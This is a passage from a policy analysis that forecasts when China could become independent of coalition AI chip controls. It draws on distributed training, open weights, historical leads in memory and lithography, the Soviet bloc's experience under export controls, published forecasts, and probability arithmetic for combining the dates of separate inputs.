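Distributed training spreads one training run over many sites. Normally the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that one such method, DiLoCo, running on eight groups of chips, performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The following year, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter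 model across three continents. The training took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about 6% of the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

Distributed training does not reduce the number of chips a run needs, and usually uses them less efficiently. It mainly makes them easier to hide, so it is a greater threat to a coalition that tracks chips than to one that denies access to them. A hundred secret sites with 15 H100s each could together perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days if they worked as efficiently as a single data centre. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

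Open weights save outsiders the most computing power. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run or modify the model without training it from scratch. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Bogaart and colleagues report that an open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

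Once a developer has released a model like that, no government can recall it, and controls on new chips will barely affect people who need only a few chips to run it. The coalition would have to prevent the release, which requires the cooperation of the states where the leading open-weight developers work, most importantly China.

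## How can the separate dates be combined into one forecast?

An outsider becomes independent only when it has a working source of every input, so the date depends on the input that takes longest to secure. For China, that input is probably memory if the aim is to train several very large models a year, and lithography if the aim is to match the leading suppliers. As a rough historical check on such dates, leads in chipmaking changed hands after about 10 to 18 years when followers could buy foreign equipment freely. The Soviet bloc, which faced Western export controls, never caught up.

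### How long earlier leads lasted

| Product | Leading country | Approximate period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | United States | 1970–1981 | 11 years |
| Memory chips | Japan | 1981–1999 | 18 years |
| Memory chips | South Korea | Since 1999 | 27 years so far |
| Lithography machines | United States | 1976 to late 1980s | About 10 years |
| Lithography machines | Japan | Late 1980s to 2002 | About 15 years |
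| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Since 2002 | 24 years so far |

In the 1970s, Japanese companies kept catching up with one generation of DRAM just as American companies brought out the next. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes how they broke out of this cycle by developing two generations, 16-kilobit and 64-kilobit chips, at once. Their chips also had fewer errors. When Hewlett-Packard compared suppliers in 1980, the best American company's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese company's. Japan overtook the United States in 64-kilobit chips in 1981 and had 80% of the DRAM market in 1987, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. North American companies' share of the market for all chips fell from 57.7% in 1980 to 34.9% in 1989 (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

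South Korea then used the same method against Japan. Its companies sold their first DRAM in 1984, and Samsung became the world's largest DRAM maker in 1992. Shin attributes both changes in leadership, and Samsung's long dominance since, to mass production. The winners invested heavily, expanded quickly and kept improving their processes.

CXMT is expanding rapidly, as South Korean companies did in the 1980s, and public money should help it keep investing when memory prices fall. But South Korea still imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment in 1989, and its companies could choose the best machines on the market. CXMT can't buy EUV machines, so it would probably need longer than the eight years Samsung took to go from its first product to market leadership.

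Leadership in lithography changed hands in a similar way. The American company GCA launched the first commercial stepper, a machine that prints a wafer one field at a time, in 1976. Chuma (2005), in *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, writes that GCA had almost the whole market when Nikon introduced its own stepper in 1980. American toolmakers' share of lithography fell from nearly 90% in the late 1970s to under 20% a decade later. Nikon was the world leader by 1990, and Nikon and Canon together held 70–75% of the market until about 1995. ASML's share rose from under 10% in 1990 to more than 50% in 2002.

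The date of that last change depends on the measure. Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?* puts ASML's share of machines sold at only 22.4% in 2001 and 57.0% in 2011. Its share of machines may have lagged its share of revenue because its machines cost more.

Nikon's rise is an encouraging precedent for Aishengna, the Shanghai maker of immersion machines. Nikon's first stepper came out of a research project that the Japanese government supported, and its main customers were the Japanese companies that were taking over the DRAM market. Aishengna similarly has state owners and local customers who must buy Chinese equipment. But Nikon was chasing a product four years old, while ASML has been selling immersion machines for about two decades. Lithography machines have also become much harder to build. By 2000, an ASML machine already had about eight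 times as many sensors and motors as one from 1989.

### The Soviet bloc under export controls

The Soviet bloc is the closest precedent for a follower under export controls. Through the committee CoCom, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland restricted sales of advanced technology to communist states. The CIA judged in *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) that copying American chips kept the Soviet Union more than three years behind, because it needed at least that long to adapt a chip and begin pilot production. Low yields also limited volume production. The CIA cited an estimate that Soviet factories would have made over ten times as many chips with American processes and equipment.

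East Germany spent heavily on microelectronics but hardly narrowed its gap. Its leaders learned in 1977 that the industry was up to nine years behind, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2021). *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, a review of three histories of East German technology, reports that the industry was still seven or eight years behind the United States in the late 1980s, and that its share of the world market had halved over the decade to 0.4%. According to the same review, East Germany made only about half a million 256-kilobit memory chips, when a normal production run was at least 120 million.

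China has much better prospects than East Germany did. It has a huge home market, can still buy many kinds of foreign equipment, and has companies that sell electronics worldwide. But the Soviet case is still evidence that a follower can stay several years behind for decades if it mostly copies and cannot buy the best tools.

The Soviet armed forces still had chips despite the lasting lag. The CIA noted that they often put new chips into weapons while factories were still making prototypes, whereas the United States usually waited for full production. A government that needs only a small number of chips can use them long before its industry is competitive.

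### The slowest input sets the date

An outsider needs only one route to each input. It could print chips with immersion machines or with EUV machines, for example, and whichever becomes available first will do. But it needs every input, so the last one to become available decides when it is independent:

T = max over inputs i of (min over routes r of Tᵢᵣ)

Tᵢᵣ is the year in which route r can supply input i at the needed scale, and T is the year of independence.

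The forecast depends heavily on the scale China needs to reach. For several very large training runs a year, SMIC's multipatterning is good enough, Chinese packaging should be ready by 2028 and Chinese memory by about 2030, so the formula gives about 2030. That date assumes that SMIC and CXMT can keep using the immersion machines they bought from ASML. If those machines stopped working for lack of service, China would need enough of its own, which could take until 2031 or later. To match the leading suppliers, China would need EUV in volume, which was estimated for 2033 to 2037.

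Taking the latest of several central estimates gives a date that is too early, because each input has its own chance of being late. If three independent inputs each have an even chance of being ready by 2035, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight.

Forecasters can avoid this mistake by combining probabilities for a fixed year. Suppose that by some year China has a 50% chance of adequate lithography, an 80% chance of adequate memory and a 90% chance of adequate packaging. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the three are independent, the chance of having them all is

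0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36%.

If success in the three inputs is fully correlated, so that memory and packaging always succeed when lithography does, China has a 50% chance of having all three. The chance cannot be higher, because China cannot have all three without lithography. If success in one input instead tends to come with failure in another, the chance could be as low as 20%.

Correlation between routes to the same input has the opposite effect. The 50% for lithography could come from two independent routes with chances of 35% and 23%, since 1 − 0.65 × 0.77 is about 0.5. But if both routes were EUV machines that differed only in their light source, both would need excellent mirrors. In the worst case, the second route would succeed only when the first did, and the chance for lithography would fall to 35%. A long list of Chinese EUV projects therefore raises China's chances less than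 the same number of independent routes would.

### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts range from near self-sufficiency by 2030 to a lag of more than a decade, largely because they measure different things. The banks Morgan Stanley, in *China's AI Accelerators*, and Bernstein, in figures reported by Forkast, forecast how much of China's demand Chinese companies will meet. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* gives a date for each input. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimate the chances of specific events, as in *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* also collects several older predictions.

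| Who made the forecast | When | What it measures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2026 | Share of Chinese demand for AI accelerators that Chinese companies meet | 86% by 2030 |
| Bernstein | Reported in 2026 | Same, for AI chips | 55% by 2027, with capacity above demand by 2028 |
| Futurum | Undated | Independence in memory | 2027–2028 |
| Metaculus, 49 forecasters | June 2026 | A Chinese process of 3 nm or finer | 75% by 2030 |
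| Metaculus, 51 forecasters | June 2026 | A Chinese fab using EUV in volume production | 87% before 2033 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei's chip performance compared with Nvidia's | Three to four years behind until at least 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools | By 2030 |
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | China's lag | 10 to 15 years |

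The banks' forecasts are compatible with Epoch AI's because a self-sufficiency rate depends on how much demand the bank expects. A country that wanted 2 million H100-equivalents a year and made 1.7 million would be 85% self-sufficient, but its output would be less than 2% of what Nvidia could make in 2028. Index.vn reports a different Morgan Stanley forecast of 76% self-sufficiency by 2030, which assumes only 50,000 wafers a month at 12 nm and below. China could hardly meet three-quarters of its demand with so few wafers unless that demand were small by American standards.

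Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei to last even when output is measured by total memory bandwidth, which favours Huawei, instead of computing power. On that measure, it expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Futurum's date for memory looks too early. Futurum assumes that CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026 and will have HBM4 in 2027, but in October CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E.

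The Metaculus forecast for EUV is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. It gives China an 87% chance of using EUV in volume before 2033, whereas the estimate based on ASML's history has production starting between 2033 and 2037. The question's title does not require the machine to be Chinese, so a deal that let ASML sell to SMIC might count. The AI Futures Project also warns that Metaculus forecasts are sensitive to wording. The forecasts of 51 people are still a reason to take a date before 2033 more seriously, but 87% seems much too high for a programme whose prototype had not exposed a wafer by August 2026.

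Node names cause a similar problem in the 3 nm forecast. SMIC could call a process "3 nm-class" without matching the transistor density of TSMC's 3 nm chips. Metaculus users gave a 21% chance that a Chinese fab would have a process with more than 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. That threshold is about two-thirds of the density of the 3 nm process TSMC uses for Rubin.

Expert surveys add little. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed seven experts in 2021, but the AI Futures Project considers the survey's wording vague. Company targets have a poor record. In an analysis for CSIS, Harithas relayed reports that Huawei was aiming for 5 nm production with an EUV prototype by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027. The 2026 target has almost certainly slipped. But Harithas expects China to hide its progress, so the United States might learn of a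 major advance one or two years late. A lack of public evidence is therefore only a weak sign that nothing has happened.

### War or blockade over Taiwan

In a war or blockade, coalition members would lose most of their new accelerators. China would lose less at first because it no longer gets AI chips openly from TSMC. But it would probably lose foreign parts, materials and service engineers, which would push back its dates for lithography and memory.

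The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the best evidence of how suppliers might react to an attack on Taiwan. Within about two months, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had all restricted technology exports to Russia. A boycott of China would cost these economies far more, because China buys far more from them than Russia did. But an attack on Taiwan would threaten them more directly.

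The same war showed that chipmakers can replace some inputs quickly. When two Ukrainian companies that supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon stopped production in March 2022, chipmakers managed with stocks and other suppliers. Stocks and other suppliers could not replace TSMC's fabs. A blockade might therefore narrow China's gap with the leaders while delaying its own chip industry's independence.

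### A deal that lifts controls

The effect of a deal would depend on whether it covered chips or tools. Selling finished chips to China can undercut Chinese chipmakers. This happened to East Germany when it was close to mass-producing a 16-bit chip that it hoped to sell throughout the Soviet bloc. CoCom removed such chips from its export control list, and East Germany's customers could then buy them from the West.

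Beijing seems determined to avoid this. It limited purchases of Nvidia's H200. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) expected the sales to have little effect on China's efforts to make its own chips. In May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast.

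A deal on tools would matter much more, because it would give China a new route to several inputs at once. Rapidus hopes to get from a pilot line with imported EUV machines to mass production in about three years, which is a rough guide to the time needed. SMIC has more manufacturing experience but has none with EUV. If ASML could sell to it freely, SMIC might mass-produce chips with EUV three to five years after the first delivery. So a deal in 2027 could bring China's date for advanced lithography forward to the early 2030s, and CXMT could use the same machines to make better memory.

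### Theft of designs

Soviet-bloc spies acquired much chip technology. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes how one East European intelligence service used dummy companies in Western Europe to obtain microelectronics and other advanced technologies. East Germany smuggled in two whole chip factories. But its suppliers could not openly provide long-term service, and a finished chip reveals little about how it was made. The CIA concluded that export controls and the difficulty of reverse engineering had frustrated Soviet efforts to catch up by buying or stealing technology.

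Theft could help China more, because it has the experienced engineers and large factories to use stolen knowledge. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to prison for leaking DRAM process technology to CXMT. Stolen process recipes could save a memory maker years of trial and error. An Nvidia chip design would be less useful, since SMIC cannot make a 3 nm design on its 7 nm lines without major changes. Plans for an EUV mirror would not give China the equipment or skill to polish one.

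### AI that speeds up engineering

AI already helps with some chip engineering. In 2024 Nvidia said generative AI had doubled the speed of cuLitho, its software for calculating mask patterns, which TSMC was beginning to use in production. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Both are computing tasks, in which an AI system can test many ideas quickly.

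Building and testing machines is slower. Suppose a toolmaking programme would take ten years, with four spent on design and analysis and six on making parts, running machines and waiting for wafers. If AI made the design and analysis ten times faster but didn't speed up the rest, the programme would still take 6.4 years. Saving 3.6 years would be a very large gain for China's EUV programme. AI could save more time if it also reduced the number of physical tests, but no published result shows that it has done so for a lithography machine.

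Coalition members' greater computing power would let them use such AI more widely and help them keep their lead. But China could still become independent sooner, because independence depends only on what China can make for itself.

### How much shared shocks matter

A shock that affects every input makes their dates correlated, but this may hardly change the combined forecast. For example, the illustrative chances of 50%, 80% and 90% could include a one-in-five chance of a deal on tools that would raise all three to 95%. Without a deal, the chances would then have to be about 39%, 76% and 89% to give the same averages. The overall chance of having all three inputs would be 38%, compared with 36% if they were independent. Raising the chance for lithography alone from 50% to 60% would have a larger effect, bringing the independent result to 43%. Forecasters should therefore probably spend more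 effort on the slowest input than on estimating correlations.
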